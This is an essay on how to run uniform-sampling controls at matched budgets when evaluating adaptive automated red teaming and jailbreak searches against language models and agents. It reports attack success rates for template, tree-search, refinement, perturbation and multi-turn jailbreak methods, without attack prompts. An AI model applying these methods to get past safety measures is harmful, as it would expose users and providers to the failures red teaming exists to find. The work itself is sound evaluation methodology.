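# Uniform sampling at equal budget as a control for adaptive red teaming

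## What the uniform control is and which claim it tests

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find inputs that make it fail before users or criminals find them. For example, a chatbot might comply with a request it should refuse, or a booking agent might cancel the wrong flight. Much of this work is now automated. A program picks a test case, sends it to the system, records whether the system failed, and picks the next one. The search is adaptive if earlier results influence later choices. People who build adaptive searches usually claim that this influence helps them find more failures than they would without it. The uniform control tests this claim by repeating the search with the same budget but picking every test case uniformly at random, regardless of earlier results.

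Any such search has a *search space*, the set of test cases, scenarios or strategy combinations it draws from, and a *target*, the AI system under test. A *judge* (a person, a program or another model) decides whether a response counts as a failure. The *budget* limits how much of a resource the search may use, usually queries, where one query is one request to the target that returns one response. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next query. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each response, and distinguish it from the true standard of failure, which the judge only approximates.

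A control is possible because the policy can be changed separately from the other parts. *Value Probes* (2026), for instance, treats a red-team audit as a search through a tree of possible conversations, and its test harness can guide the same search with any estimate of how promising a conversation is. The uniform control likewise changes only the policy, replacing it with uniform sampling while keeping the search space, target, judge and budget the same.

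### One loop, with and without feedback

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, give a worked case. Their search space holds 70 airline customer-service scenarios, and the target is an agent built on GPT-4o. The budget counts trials, each of them a whole conversation. The simplest of their Thompson sampling policies (Thompson sampling is a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs) works like this:

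1. For each scenario the policy keeps a probability distribution over its failure rate. At the start every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.
2. It draws one random value from each distribution and multiplies it by a fixed impact score, from 1 for a read-only request to 5 for an irreversible action.
3. It runs the scenario with the highest product.
4. The judge compares the outcome with a reference solution and returns "failed" or "did not fail".
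5. The policy updates that scenario's distribution and goes back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The choice at step t follows a rule π(x | H), where H is the history of everything observed so far. Removing the feedback means removing H. The judge still scores every trial, but the scores are only logged. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury ran this version in two forms, a round-robin that cycles through all the scenarios in a fixed order and a random draw at each trial. At 50 trials the two had similar results, with 62.2 and 59.9 impact-weighted failures respectively.

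The policy has the impact score in step 2 before the first trial, so the score is not feedback. A policy that sorted scenarios by impact and ignored the results would be non-adaptive but not uniform. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how much such prior knowledge can help. One of its policies sorts a library of 30 attacks by their past success rates on other requests, then works down that list in the same order for every request, without learning from the current target. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its first attempt succeeded for 92% of harmful requests. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded for 36% at the first attempt and 77% within five.

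If an adaptive policy starts from past success rates and beats a uniform arm, the whole gain may come from those rates rather than from feedback during the test. The uniform control measures the combined effect of everything the adaptive arm adds to blind choice. To isolate the effect of feedback, a study has to start both arms from the same knowledge or add a third arm that has the prior knowledge but no feedback. *CART* (2026) calls for similar caution. It reports that adaptive search used a fixed budget more productively than static replay, which reruns stored test cases. If only the adaptive arm can write new test cases, the difference between the arms combines the effect of a larger search space with the effect of feedback.

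### Existence, rate and comparison

Red-teaming reports make three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

One case that someone else can reproduce is enough to show that a failure exists, whether that case came from a lucky guess or a clever search. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism.

A claim that failures occur at a given rate needs a known sampling distribution. A 12% failure rate, for example, depends on which queries were sent. An adaptive policy concentrates its queries where the target has already failed, so its share of hits (queries that the judge marks as failures, repeats included) reflects the policy's choices as much as the target's behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point formally. They treat an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a failure,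 as an estimate of a probability that has no definite value until someone specifies the distribution of requests.

The claim that a policy "finds more" needs a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues use the analogy of a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, we can't tell whether the treatment helps without knowing the survival rate in a control group, say 40%. Both groups must also be measured on the same outcome, so three-year survival in one shouldn't be compared with two-year survival in the other.

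For red teaming, the quantity that the comparison estimates is the *discovery advantage*:

A(B) = E[D_adaptive(B)] − E[D_uniform(B)]

Here B is the budget and D is the number of discoveries an arm makes with it. E is the average over many runs, where a run is one complete execution of a policy from one random seed. D may count every hit or count each distinct failure once, and this choice can change the answer without changing the formula.

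Suppose an adaptive policy is reported to have found 60 failures in 500 queries over 50 scenarios. A uniform arm would send 10 queries to each scenario. If every scenario fails 12% of the time, the uniform arm would also find 60 failures on average, as would any other policy, so A(500) is zero. Suppose instead that five scenarios fail 60% of the time and the other 45 never fail. The uniform arm sends 50 queries to those five and finds 30 failures on average. The adaptive policy found its 60 by sending them 100 queries, so A(500) is +30. In a third case, half the scenarios fail 25% of the time and the other half 5%. The uniform arm then finds 62.5 + 12.5 = 75 failures on average. An adaptive policy that had a few chance hits early on in the 5% half, and kept returning there for 325 of its 500 queries, finds 60 on average, so A(500) is −15. The reported result is the same in all three cases,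 and a reader can't tell them apart from the 60 failures, however detailed their description.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury report both terms, so we can calculate their A(B). The figures below are impact-weighted failures, averaged over 30 replays of the same 824 recorded trials. The adaptive arm is their full policy, which also uses features of each scenario that are available before any trial.

| Budget (trials) | Adaptive | Round-robin | A(B) | Ratio |
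|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 215.4 | 62.2 | 153.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 374.7 | 124.1 | 250.6 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 906.2 | 372.3 | 533.9 | 2.4 |
| 700 | 1,053.6 | 858.0 | 195.6 | 1.2 |

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury conclude that the advantage shrinks as the budget grows. This is true of the ratio, but the difference more than triples between 50 and 300 trials before it falls. It has to fall eventually because at 824 trials both arms would have run every available trial. An advantage reported without its budget is therefore close to meaningless. The experiment also helps with the problem of prior knowledge because one arm uses observed failure rates and ignores impact. At 50 trials that arm scored 166.2, 104.0 above round-robin, so feedback without any prior knowledge was enough to produce about two thirds of the full policy's lead.

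### Why the control belongs to the method

The uniform arm supplies one of the two terms in A(B), and an error of ten discoveries there shifts the estimate as much as the same error in the adaptive arm. The control therefore deserves as much care as the adaptive arm, but rarely gets it.

Replication is the simplest case. Suppose results in both arms have run-to-run variance σ². If a study runs the adaptive policy 30 times and the control once, its estimate of A(B) has variance σ²(1/30 + 1), or about 1.03σ², nearly all of it from the single control run. Splitting the 31 runs into 16 and 15 reduces the variance to about 0.13σ², an eighth as much.

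The uniform control also needs tuning, because "uniform" does not specify the range to sample from. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) searches for environments that defeat AI models which control robots. Its uniform baseline sampled each environment parameter across the whole valid range. Many of the resulting environments were so strange that the models failed in them consistently, and the study did not count most of these as fair test cases. After 3,200 attempts, the baseline had made 0 valid discoveries against one model, about 29 against a second and about 179 against a third, averaged over three trials. Another non-adaptive sampler, which stayed near the default settings, did better than the uniform baseline against the two weaker models. The zero therefore mostly reflects the choice of range. These results are in an appendix,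 where controls are usually reported and few readers would question the range.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a starker example in a large published comparison of 17 attack methods. The methods had about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, which sent each request unaltered, had one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests, the best method for 88%, and most of the others for less than 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered requests 50 attempts each and raised the temperature (the setting that makes a model's responses more varied), the success rate rose to 83%. The 83% comes from a different judge than the 31% and the 88%, so the five-point gap to the best method is uncertain, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The change of judge could also account for part of the rise from 31% to 83%,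 but 52 points is a large difference, and the extra attempts at a higher temperature probably explain most of it.

### Is a baseline only a sanity check?

Many researchers would think this is too much attention to give a baseline. They would treat the uniform control as a sanity check, run once to confirm that the new method isn't broken, and then move on to the comparison that matters, which is with the best existing method. This view has considerable merit. A red team with a limited budget wants to know which available tool finds the most failures, and has little use for a breakdown of why. Beating the best existing method can also imply beating uniform sampling, if that method has already beaten uniform sampling on the same target at the same budget.

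*Red-TTT* (2026) compared two established adaptive methods, one built on iterative refinement and one on tree search, with independent sampling from an attacker model at the same query budget. Both did worse than independent sampling in the configurations it tested. A new method could therefore have beaten both and still have found less than a search with no feedback. Beating another adaptive method shows that one use of feedback is better than another, but not that either helps. *Red-TTT* could support the stronger claim that its own use of feedback helps because it included a control, a frozen copy of its attacker model that never updated on results. At 120 queries per request, the updating version did better, and on one target the frozen copy needed about 17 times as many samples to catch up.

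The practical version of the objection is also somewhat self-defeating, because uniform sampling is one of the existing methods, and the cheapest to build and easiest to run in parallel. A red team that only wants the best tool for its money still has to know how well uniform sampling performs.

The same argument is under way in code evolution, where a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the system keeps and recombines the promising ones. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave independent sampling the same $20 per problem as ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolution system. Sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and on eight of ten optimisation problems where both generated 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues also distinguish existence from comparison, arguing that a discovery made with a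 method is not evidence that the method is good. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) replies that their simple baselines do not consistently surpass the leading evolution systems in any domain they tested, and do worse in the three domains that it tested itself. The two papers can both be right, because matching or beating ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems does not show that sampling is better. With one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, that result is weak evidence either way, but it does show that the value of the evolutionary method could not be taken for granted.

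### History: random search as a control

The idea is older than language-model red teaming. It became established in machine learning through work on hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that a researcher fixes before training a model. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) mainly wanted to replace grid search, which tries every combination of preset values, with random search. They also compared random search with an adaptive method, in which an expert tuned networks with up to 32 settings by looking at each round of results. Random search used 128 trials to the expert's average of 41, and found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. They proposed random search as "a natural baseline against which to judge progress" in adaptive methods, and did not claim that it was the best method.

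Seven years later, neural architecture search, the automatic design of neural networks, had random baselines, but they tried very few architectures. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, noted that on a standard language-modelling task, the random baseline had tried one architecture in one earlier study and eight in another. Their own random search tried over 300 with the same two GPU-days as DARTS, a leading method. It reached a perplexity (an error measure where lower is better) of 56.4, compared with 59.4 for the eight-architecture baseline and 55.7 for DARTS, so the gap to DARTS shrank from 3.7 points to 0.7. Some of the improvement must come from feedback, because their search drew architectures at random but stopped training the weak ones early. A second random variant scored 55.5 with one set of seeds and 56.5 with another,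 a difference larger than the remaining gap.

In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues studied programs that swap words in a text until a classifier changes its output. They objected that new search algorithms were often introduced together with a new search space, so nobody could tell which of the two had raised the success rate. They held the space fixed and added an ablation that tried words in random order instead of ranking them by importance first. Against one classifier on restaurant and business reviews, with one source of synonyms, random order succeeded on 72.3% of texts and a ranking based on deleting each word succeeded on 91.9%. On film reviews with a different source of synonyms, the ranking gave no advantage, with 17.6% for random order and 17.0% for the ranking. Computing the ranking also uses queries, and at the smallest budgets random order did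 better.

In hyperparameter tuning, adaptive methods later clearly beat random search. *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports a competition on hidden problems with 128 evaluations per run. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search. Random search would have needed about 15,500 evaluations, 121 times the budget, to match the winner's score. The organisers set up the random baseline carefully, sampling each setting on a suitable scale, logarithmic where that made sense, and running the baseline 256 times on every problem.

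## Defining the uniform sampler

"Uniform sampling" is an incomplete description without the units that get equal shares of the budget, which could be raw parameters, prompts, scenarios, harm categories or combinations of attack strategies. The choice of units can determine whether the adaptive policy outperforms the uniform sampler.

### Uniform over what?

A pool of 1,000 prompts in ten harm categories might have 900 prompts in one category and the remaining 100 spread across the other nine, about 11 each. With 100 queries, a sampler that is uniform over prompts sends about 90 to the large category and about one to each small category. On average, it misses nearly three of the nine small categories. A sampler that is uniform over categories sends ten queries to each, so a prompt in a small category is about 81 times as likely to be drawn as a prompt in the large one.

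| | Uniform over prompts | Uniform over categories |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the large category | 90 | 10 |
| Queries to the nine small categories | 10 | 90 |
| Expected hits if the large category fails 2% of the time and the small ones 20% | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Expected hits if the large category fails 20% of the time and the small ones 2% | 18.2 | 3.8 |

An adaptive policy that scores 12 hits beats one of these controls by 8.2 hits and loses to the other by 6.2. Swapping the failure rates would swap the two controls' scores, so neither unit gives a weaker control in general.

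The control should sample uniformly from whatever options the adaptive policy chooses among. *CART*, for instance, picks a risk category by Thompson sampling, and a language model then writes a prompt for that category. The matching control picks the category uniformly and keeps the later steps the same. A policy that ranks individual prompts needs a control that is uniform over prompts. If a policy chooses at both levels, the control has to be uniform at both, and researchers have to report this in the write-up.

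When prompts can combine tactics, the sampler's designer must also choose what to sample uniformly. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests a policy that learns which requests and tactics to combine against a control that combines them at random. If there are 20 tactics and a prompt may use up to three, there are 1,350 possible sets, of which 1,140 (84%) contain three tactics. A sampler that is uniform over sets will rarely try a tactic on its own, while one that first picks the number of tactics uniformly will do so a third of the time.

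Continuous parameters have the same problem with scale. For a setting that runs from 0.001 to 1, uniform sampling on a linear scale puts 90% of draws above 0.1, compared with only a third on a logarithmic scale.

### Independent draws, draws without replacement and round-robin

With independent draws, the sampler can pick the same unit more than once. For 100 scenarios and 100 queries, the chance that a given scenario gets no query is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the sampler misses about 37 scenarios. After 300 queries it still misses about five. Drawing without replacement removes each scenario from the pool after its query, so 100 queries cover all 100 scenarios. Round-robin in a shuffled order also covers all 100, then starts another cycle.

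The average number of hits is the same for all three because each scenario gets one query on average, but the spread differs. If 20 of the 100 scenarios always fail and the rest never do, round-robin produces 20 hits every time, while independent draws average 20 with a standard deviation of 4.

Round-robin also finds more distinct failures on average. In the same example, it finds all 20 failing scenarios, while independent draws find about 12.7. A scenario with failure rate p fails at least once in n queries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Each extra query raises this probability by less than the one before, so giving every scenario exactly one query finds more distinct failures than giving each a random number of queries that averages one. The gap is small when scenarios fail only occasionally. If every scenario fails on 10% of queries, round-robin finds 10 distinct failures on average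 and independent draws find 9.5.

This explains why Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, whose score counts repeated failures, saw so little difference between their round-robin and random arms, even at 700 trials (858.0 and 870.5 impact-weighted failures, respectively).

Round-robin is therefore the better default, and it is also common usage. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026), a theoretical paper on adaptive sampling, defines uniform sampling as round-robin, and *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Smart-Contract Fuzzing* (2026) likewise gives each contract an equal share of the budget. The order needs shuffling, because if the 1,000-prompt file above starts with the large category, an unshuffled round-robin uses all its first 100 queries on that category.

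When the search space is far larger than the budget, replacement hardly matters, since 1,000 independent draws from a million combinations produce only about 0.5 repeats on average. Continuous parameters have no list to cycle through, but Latin hypercube sampling comes close to a round-robin. It cuts each parameter's range into as many equal slices as there are samples and takes one value from each slice. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which searches for failures of a robot arm, uses this method for its uniform sampler.

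### What both arms share

The uniform and adaptive arms should use the same generator, filters, deduplication, retries and judge. They should differ only in whether feedback, meaning the target's responses and the judge's verdicts on them, influences the choice of the next test case. The uniform arm may still use a record of the test cases it has already sent to avoid repeats, because that record contains no feedback.

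Some components have both a part that uses verdicts and a part that doesn't. To keep its prompts varied, *CART* gives its prompt-writing model short descriptions of the 12 most recent prompts and the five with the highest risk scores. Only the second list depends on verdicts, so a uniform version of the system would drop it and keep the first.

Filters are easy to overlook. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) compares a language-model agent that designs energy systems with random search. A validator checks the agent's designs before simulation, but not those from random search. If a random design has no heat source, it is still simulated, and the infeasible result counts against the budget. If 40% of random designs were invalid in this way, only 180 of 300 evaluations would test valid designs.

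The instructions given to a generator matter too. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem three times with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, and three times with a minimal prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached the best previously reported result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Six runs is a small sample, but researchers who gave the hints only to the adaptive arm could easily mistake their effect for that of feedback. *BBOWP-Bench* (2026) had language models choose both a search space and an algorithm for optimisation problems, then replaced each choice separately. On the hard versions of two tasks, replacing the search space raised the score by 0.08 to 0.78. Replacing the algorithm changed the score less for all four models tested.

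The most thorough test of shared conditions in red teaming comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*. They studied five attacks that unfold over a conversation and rebuilt each one from the same five kinds of part:

- a judge
- an overall strategy
- a prompt generator
- a method for rewriting failed prompts
- a rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop

They then allowed every attack at most three retries per turn, ten interactions with the target and no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. On GPT-5, the attack that had ranked first under its own budget and judge dropped to third, as its success rate fell from 81.1% to 11.3%. The attack that had ranked last rose to second, although its rate fell from 24.1% to 18.3%.

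With the limits fixed, Zhang and colleagues started from one of the strongest attacks and replaced one part at a time. The prompt generator mattered most, while the rewriting method and control rule mattered moderately. They tested the parts in a single order and carried the best version forward at each stage, so the ranking might change with a different starting point.

They also compared two sources of variety. One arm sampled repeatedly from a single fixed strategy, and the other worked through a pool of different strategies written in advance. Both reached similar success rates, but the fixed strategy took fewer runs. Both arms kept a rewriting method and a control rule that respond to the target's behavior, so the result doesn't show an advantage for sampling without feedback.

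For multi-turn attacks, researchers have to specify which feedback they remove. An attacker model uses feedback within a conversation if it reads the target's last reply before writing the next message, while a policy that picks the next scenario based on earlier verdicts uses feedback between conversations. A test of the policy should keep feedback within conversations in both arms and allow feedback between conversations only in the adaptive arm.

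The success rate of the first query is a simple check on this setup. An adaptive arm with no prior knowledge has no results to adapt to yet, so over many runs its first query should succeed about as often as the control's. If it succeeds more often, something other than feedback is helping the adaptive arm.

### Replaying a fixed set

The static arm of *CART* partly follows this rule. It uses the same target, judge, scoring rubric and collection of stored test cases as the adaptive arm. But it sends each stored prompt unchanged, in dataset order, and has no model to write new prompts, no attack strategies and no memory.

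Unlike a uniform sampler with a generator, replay can run out of new prompts. One of the collections has 76 cases, while an adaptive run on it lasts up to 1,000 rounds. After 76 queries, replay can only repeat earlier prompts, whereas the sampler could keep producing new ones for all 1,000 rounds.

One experiment in *CART* suggests how much the generator matters. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, static replay found failures in 0% to 5.5% of tests, depending on the judge. The adaptive system averaged between 12.7% and 57.8%, depending on which of seven models wrote the prompts. All seven used the same feedback loop, so the 45-point spread comes mainly from the choice of generator, although each pairing of generator and judge had only one run. The experiment can't rule out that the same generators would have beaten replay by a wide margin without feedback.

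A proper uniform arm for this system would pick a category, a strategy and a stored case at random. The same model would then write a new prompt without seeing any results, for the same number of rounds. *CART* recommends comparisons with "randomly expanded test sets under matched budgets". Replay is still a sensible baseline for a team that now runs a fixed checklist and wants to know what the whole adaptive system would add.

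### A uniform arm that is weak by accident

A control can share every component with the adaptive arm and still be weak. The clearest case is the full-range sampler in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, which found no valid discoveries against one of the three models. The study varied 25 parameters, including object positions, the camera, the light and colors. The robot model attempted the task four times in each environment, so the budget of 3,200 attempts (rollouts) covered 800 environments. An environment counted as a valid discovery if the four attempts included at least one failure and one success.

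This rule explains the zero. If a model fails with probability p in some environment, the chance that four attempts include both a failure and a success is 1 − p^4 − (1 − p)^4. This is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 4% when p is 0.99. Wide sampling pushes p towards 1 because any of the 25 parameters can take an extreme value. If a model copes with the middle 80% of each parameter's range but always fails when any parameter is outside it, the chance that all 25 fall in the middle is 0.8^25, or 0.4%, which is about three environments out of 800.

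The study's other random baseline drew values from a bell curve around each task's default settings. It did better than the full-range sampler against the two weaker models, but only about as well against the strongest, because environments near the defaults were mostly too easy for that model. The adaptive arms also start near the defaults, then shift their sampling in response to results. Without that shifting, they would be essentially the same as this baseline. This makes it the better control for testing the effect of feedback, even though it is not strictly uniform. The full-range sampler tests whether adaptive search beats blind coverage of the whole space.

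The near-default baseline also has a weakness, because an adaptive arm may beat it just by moving farther from the default, which a wider fixed spread could have done too. A careful study would try several widths in a pilot, using queries outside the main comparison or a different model, and then fix the best one. Choosing the width after seeing the main results would introduce feedback into the control.

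### A third arm for prior knowledge

An adaptive policy that starts with prior knowledge calls for a third, informed arm. This arm gets the same knowledge, fixes its whole allocation before the first query and never changes it. If U, I and D are the average discoveries of the uniform, informed and adaptive arms, the discovery advantage splits in two:

D − U = (I − U) + (D − I)

The first bracket is the gain from prior knowledge and the second is the further gain from adaptation.

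*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* has all three arms and a fourth that uses feedback without the prior. Its prior, the attacks' past success rates, comes from a separate set of 50 requests. Feedback consists of results on earlier requests in the test. These are the shares of requests that succeeded within five attempts on GPT-5.2:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 19% | 64% |
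| Prior | 77% | 77.6% |

The adaptive policy with the prior beats random order by 58.6 points. Prior knowledge accounts for 58.0 of them and adaptation for 0.6.

The fourth arm complicates this verdict, because feedback adds 45 points when there is no prior. The two sources of information largely substitute for each other, so whichever is added first accounts for most of the gain. The three-arm split measures what adaptation adds for a team that already has the prior. For a team with a new set of attacks and no records, the top row is the relevant comparison. The results without the prior are all whole percentages, unlike the five-run averages for the policy that had both, so they probably come from single runs and the 45 points may be imprecise.

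Prior knowledge can also become outdated. When the same study put a separate safety model in front of GPT-5.2 to screen for harmful content, the informed arm's success rate fell from 77% to 19%. The policy with both sources reached 25.4%, so adaptation now added 6.4 points.

*CloakFEM* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a different kind of red teaming, which looks for changes to engineering simulations that make them use far more computing power. All versions of the system had the same permitted edits, validity check and cap of 40 queries. The full system multiplied computing use by 4.91 on average (geometric mean), compared with 3.52 without feedback from the solver and 1.24 without the generator's background knowledge.

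Researchers need to run the informed arm, which concentrates on a region suggested by prior knowledge, even if its result seems obvious. *ROBOGATE* compares three ways to spend 20,000 experiments and scores each by how well a model trained on the resulting data separates failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uniform sampling scored 0.754 and the adaptive method scored 0.780, but the paper only estimates the informed arm's score, at 0.760. By that estimate, adaptation would account for 0.020 of the 0.026 gain over uniform sampling, but an error of 0.01 in the estimate would change that share considerably.

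The prior should come from data outside the test, as it did in the scheduling study, which raises the question of whether the queries that produced it count towards the budget. The informed arm also needs a sensible rule for allocating queries based on the prior. To maximise hits, it should put the whole budget on the units with the highest expected failure rates. To maximise distinct failures, it should spread the budget more widely, because repeated queries to one unit find progressively fewer new failures.

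### Checklist for a strong control

1. The write-up names the sampling unit, and the adaptive policy chooses among the same units.
2. The control uses a shuffled round-robin, or there is a reason why independent draws cost it nothing.
3. Turning off feedback in the adaptive arm's code produces the control. If the control has its own code, someone has compared the prompts, filters, deduplication and retry rules line by line.
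4. The study reports what share of each arm's test cases were valid. A control that wastes half its budget on invalid cases needs a better range or the adaptive arm's filter.
5. The control's sampling range was fixed in advance, with about as much tuning effort as the adaptive arm received.
6. The arms perform alike on the first query, or the study can explain the difference by prior knowledge and includes an informed arm.
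7. The adaptive arm also beats the cheapest alternatives. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repeated sampling of the unaltered request and, as a stronger baseline, a random change to the prompt at each attempt.

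## Matching the budgets

A study has to choose one resource to hold equal across arms, such as queries, tokens or dollars, and report how much of the others each arm used. Two arms that each send 1,000 queries to the target can still differ tenfold in tokens, and the number of queries can differ tenfold between arms that each cost $500.

### What can be matched

| Resource | Reason to match it | What it leaves out |
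|---|---|---|
| Target queries | Every search needs them, anyone can count them, and providers limit them | All work between queries |
| Attacker-model calls | They are often the main extra cost when a language model writes the test cases | Arms without an attacker model score zero whatever else they spend |
| Judge calls | They are the scarcest resource when people do the judging | The cost of finding something to judge |
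| Tokens | A long prompt costs more than a short one | Price differences between models, and between new and cached text |
| Compute | It puts all models on one scale, whatever the hardware | Closed models, whose compute outsiders can only guess |
| Money | It is what most red teams have to ration | Prices change, so later studies can't repeat the match |
| Wall-clock time | It matters before a release deadline | Differences in hardware and parallel capacity |

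If the uniform and adaptive arms use the same generator and judge, matching the number of queries also roughly matches most other resources, because a query uses about the same amount in both. The adaptive arm still uses extra resources to choose what to try next, such as the tokens in a longer prompt that lists earlier results. Which resource is matched matters much more when the arms are different kinds of program, for example a language model that rewrites prompts and a script that changes characters at random.

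Wall-clock time can differ even between arms that share every component. Uniform sampling can send its queries in parallel, while an adaptive policy has to wait for results. With 1,000 queries of ten seconds each and up to 100 running at once, the uniform arm finishes in 100 seconds. A policy that waits for each result before sending the next query needs 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. Sending queries in batches narrows the gap, but the policy then chooses queries using older results. Comparing fuzzers, which test programs by feeding them generated inputs, involves the same choice between equal time and equal executions.

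A ten-turn conversation uses ten queries, so the matching single-turn control is ten fresh attempts rather than one. The conversation still uses more tokens than those ten attempts, because each turn resends everything before it. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the target processes 55 times that amount over the conversation, compared with ten times that amount over ten separate attempts.

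To measure the effect of the call limit, Zhang and colleagues ran their five multi-turn attacks first in their original configurations, with up to 50 calls to the target, and then under the shared limits, which allow ten. Each attack kept its own judge. Across four targets, the changes in success rate ranged from +5.0 to −35.9 points. On GPT-5, one attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% under the shared limits alone, and to 11.3% when the judging was also stricter. With the stricter judging in both runs, the limits lowered it only from 20.8% to 11.3%, so the apparent effect of a smaller budget also depends on the judge.

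### When resources disagree

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* for matching compute, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). One of their attacks draws one of eight fixed templates at random for each query, so it is close to a uniform sampler with independent draws. Another has a language model revise the prompt after each response. Against one model with 8 billion parameters, revision succeeded for 75% of requests within ten queries, and random draws succeeded for 67%. But random draws reached a 50% success rate with about half the compute, using 41 trillion operations per request compared with 80 trillion for revision.

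On three of the nine models tested with both attacks, revision had the higher success rate at ten queries, but random draws needed less compute to reach 50% on all nine. The two measures describe different points on the curve, so some of the saving may come from needing fewer queries to reach 50%, not just from using less compute per query.

Judging can take more compute than any other step. In the same experiments, the target wrote roughly 250 tokens per response, while the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, read about 2,000. Under the formula that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, the judge would need around eight times as much compute as a target of the same size.

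The relative budgets of two policies can also differ depending on whether they are measured in tokens or money. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, the policy with the highest success rate on GPT-5.2 used a language model to rank the attacks for each request, then adjusted the ranking with feedback. Within five attempts it succeeded for 79.8% of requests, compared with 77.6% for a Thompson sampling policy that didn't use a language model for ranking. The ranking used 11,885 tokens per request on top of about 2,400 for the attacks, so a gain of 2.2 points took six times as many tokens. But about 90% of the ranking model's input came from a cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, and token prices are the same for all the models involved, the policy costs only about twice as much as Thompson sampling.

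Imposing one budget on every method may take some methods away from the conditions they were designed for. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs each attack with the settings from the attack's original paper and plots success rates against average token use. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a claim that one arm finds more than another still requires comparing them at a point where both have used the same budget.

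### Eleven attacks under one limit

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 published attacks at equal numbers of target calls. It uses this unit because every attack on a closed model needs target calls and anyone can count them. Providers also limit calls and may suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Each response the target generates counts as one call, including refusals, blocked responses, responses to warm-up queries and every sample in a batch. The paper records attacker calls separately.

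For each of n requests, let s_i(B) be 1 if any of the first B responses to request i counts as a success, and 0 otherwise. Let c_i(B) be the number of the first successful call, or B if there is none. Then:

ASR@B = (1/n) Σ s_i(B)

ATC_B = (1/n) Σ c_i(B)

ATC stands for average target calls. Suppose three requests have a limit of ten calls each, and the attack succeeds on the second call for one, on the sixth for another and never for the third. ASR@10 is 67% and ATC is (2 + 6 + 10)/3 = 6.

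The attacks are three sets of fixed templates, seven searches driven by a language model, and repeated random perturbation, which resends a request with random changes to its characters. On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree search driven by a language model had a success rate of 60.5% at 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated perturbation. At 100 calls, the tree search reached 91.5% and repeated perturbation reached 96.0%. Someone who tested both attacks at 5 calls would therefore have recommended a different one than someone who tested both at 100, even though each comparison used equal budgets.

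The averages over five targets on a second benchmark of 100 requests show the same crossing:

| Target calls | Repeated perturbation | Tree search | Iterative refinement | Rewriting search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 0.8% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 36.8% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% | 97.8% |
| 50 | 68.8% | 65.4% | 47.8% | 98.4% |
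| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 54.4% | 99.4% |

Perturbation and iterative refinement cross twice, though the gaps at 5 and 10 calls are small enough to be noise.

On the main benchmark of 200 requests, repeated perturbation averaged 81.3% at 100 calls. Six of the seven searches driven by a language model averaged between 27.7% and 70.3%. The seventh, the rewriting search, averaged 98.7% and needed only 3.9 target calls per request, but it used many attacker calls. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed a limit of one target call but averaged 17.5 attacker calls. Iterative refinement needed a limit of 13 target calls and averaged 7.1 attacker calls. The rewriting search also calls a filter model after each rewrite, and He and colleagues leave those calls out of both counts.

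Repeated perturbation is a non-adaptive baseline, but it does not sample uniformly over strategies, because it uses only one strategy and varies the surface of the prompt. Its lead over the tree search therefore reflects both the difference in feedback and the difference in search space. A uniform control for the tree search would have the same attacker model write prompts without seeing any responses, but the study did not include one.

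The fixed templates support the same conclusion. They use no feedback either, and the best set averaged 90.7% with at most eight calls per request, while another set averaged 24.1%. The difference comes from the knowledge their designers put in, which is prior knowledge in the sense of the previous section.

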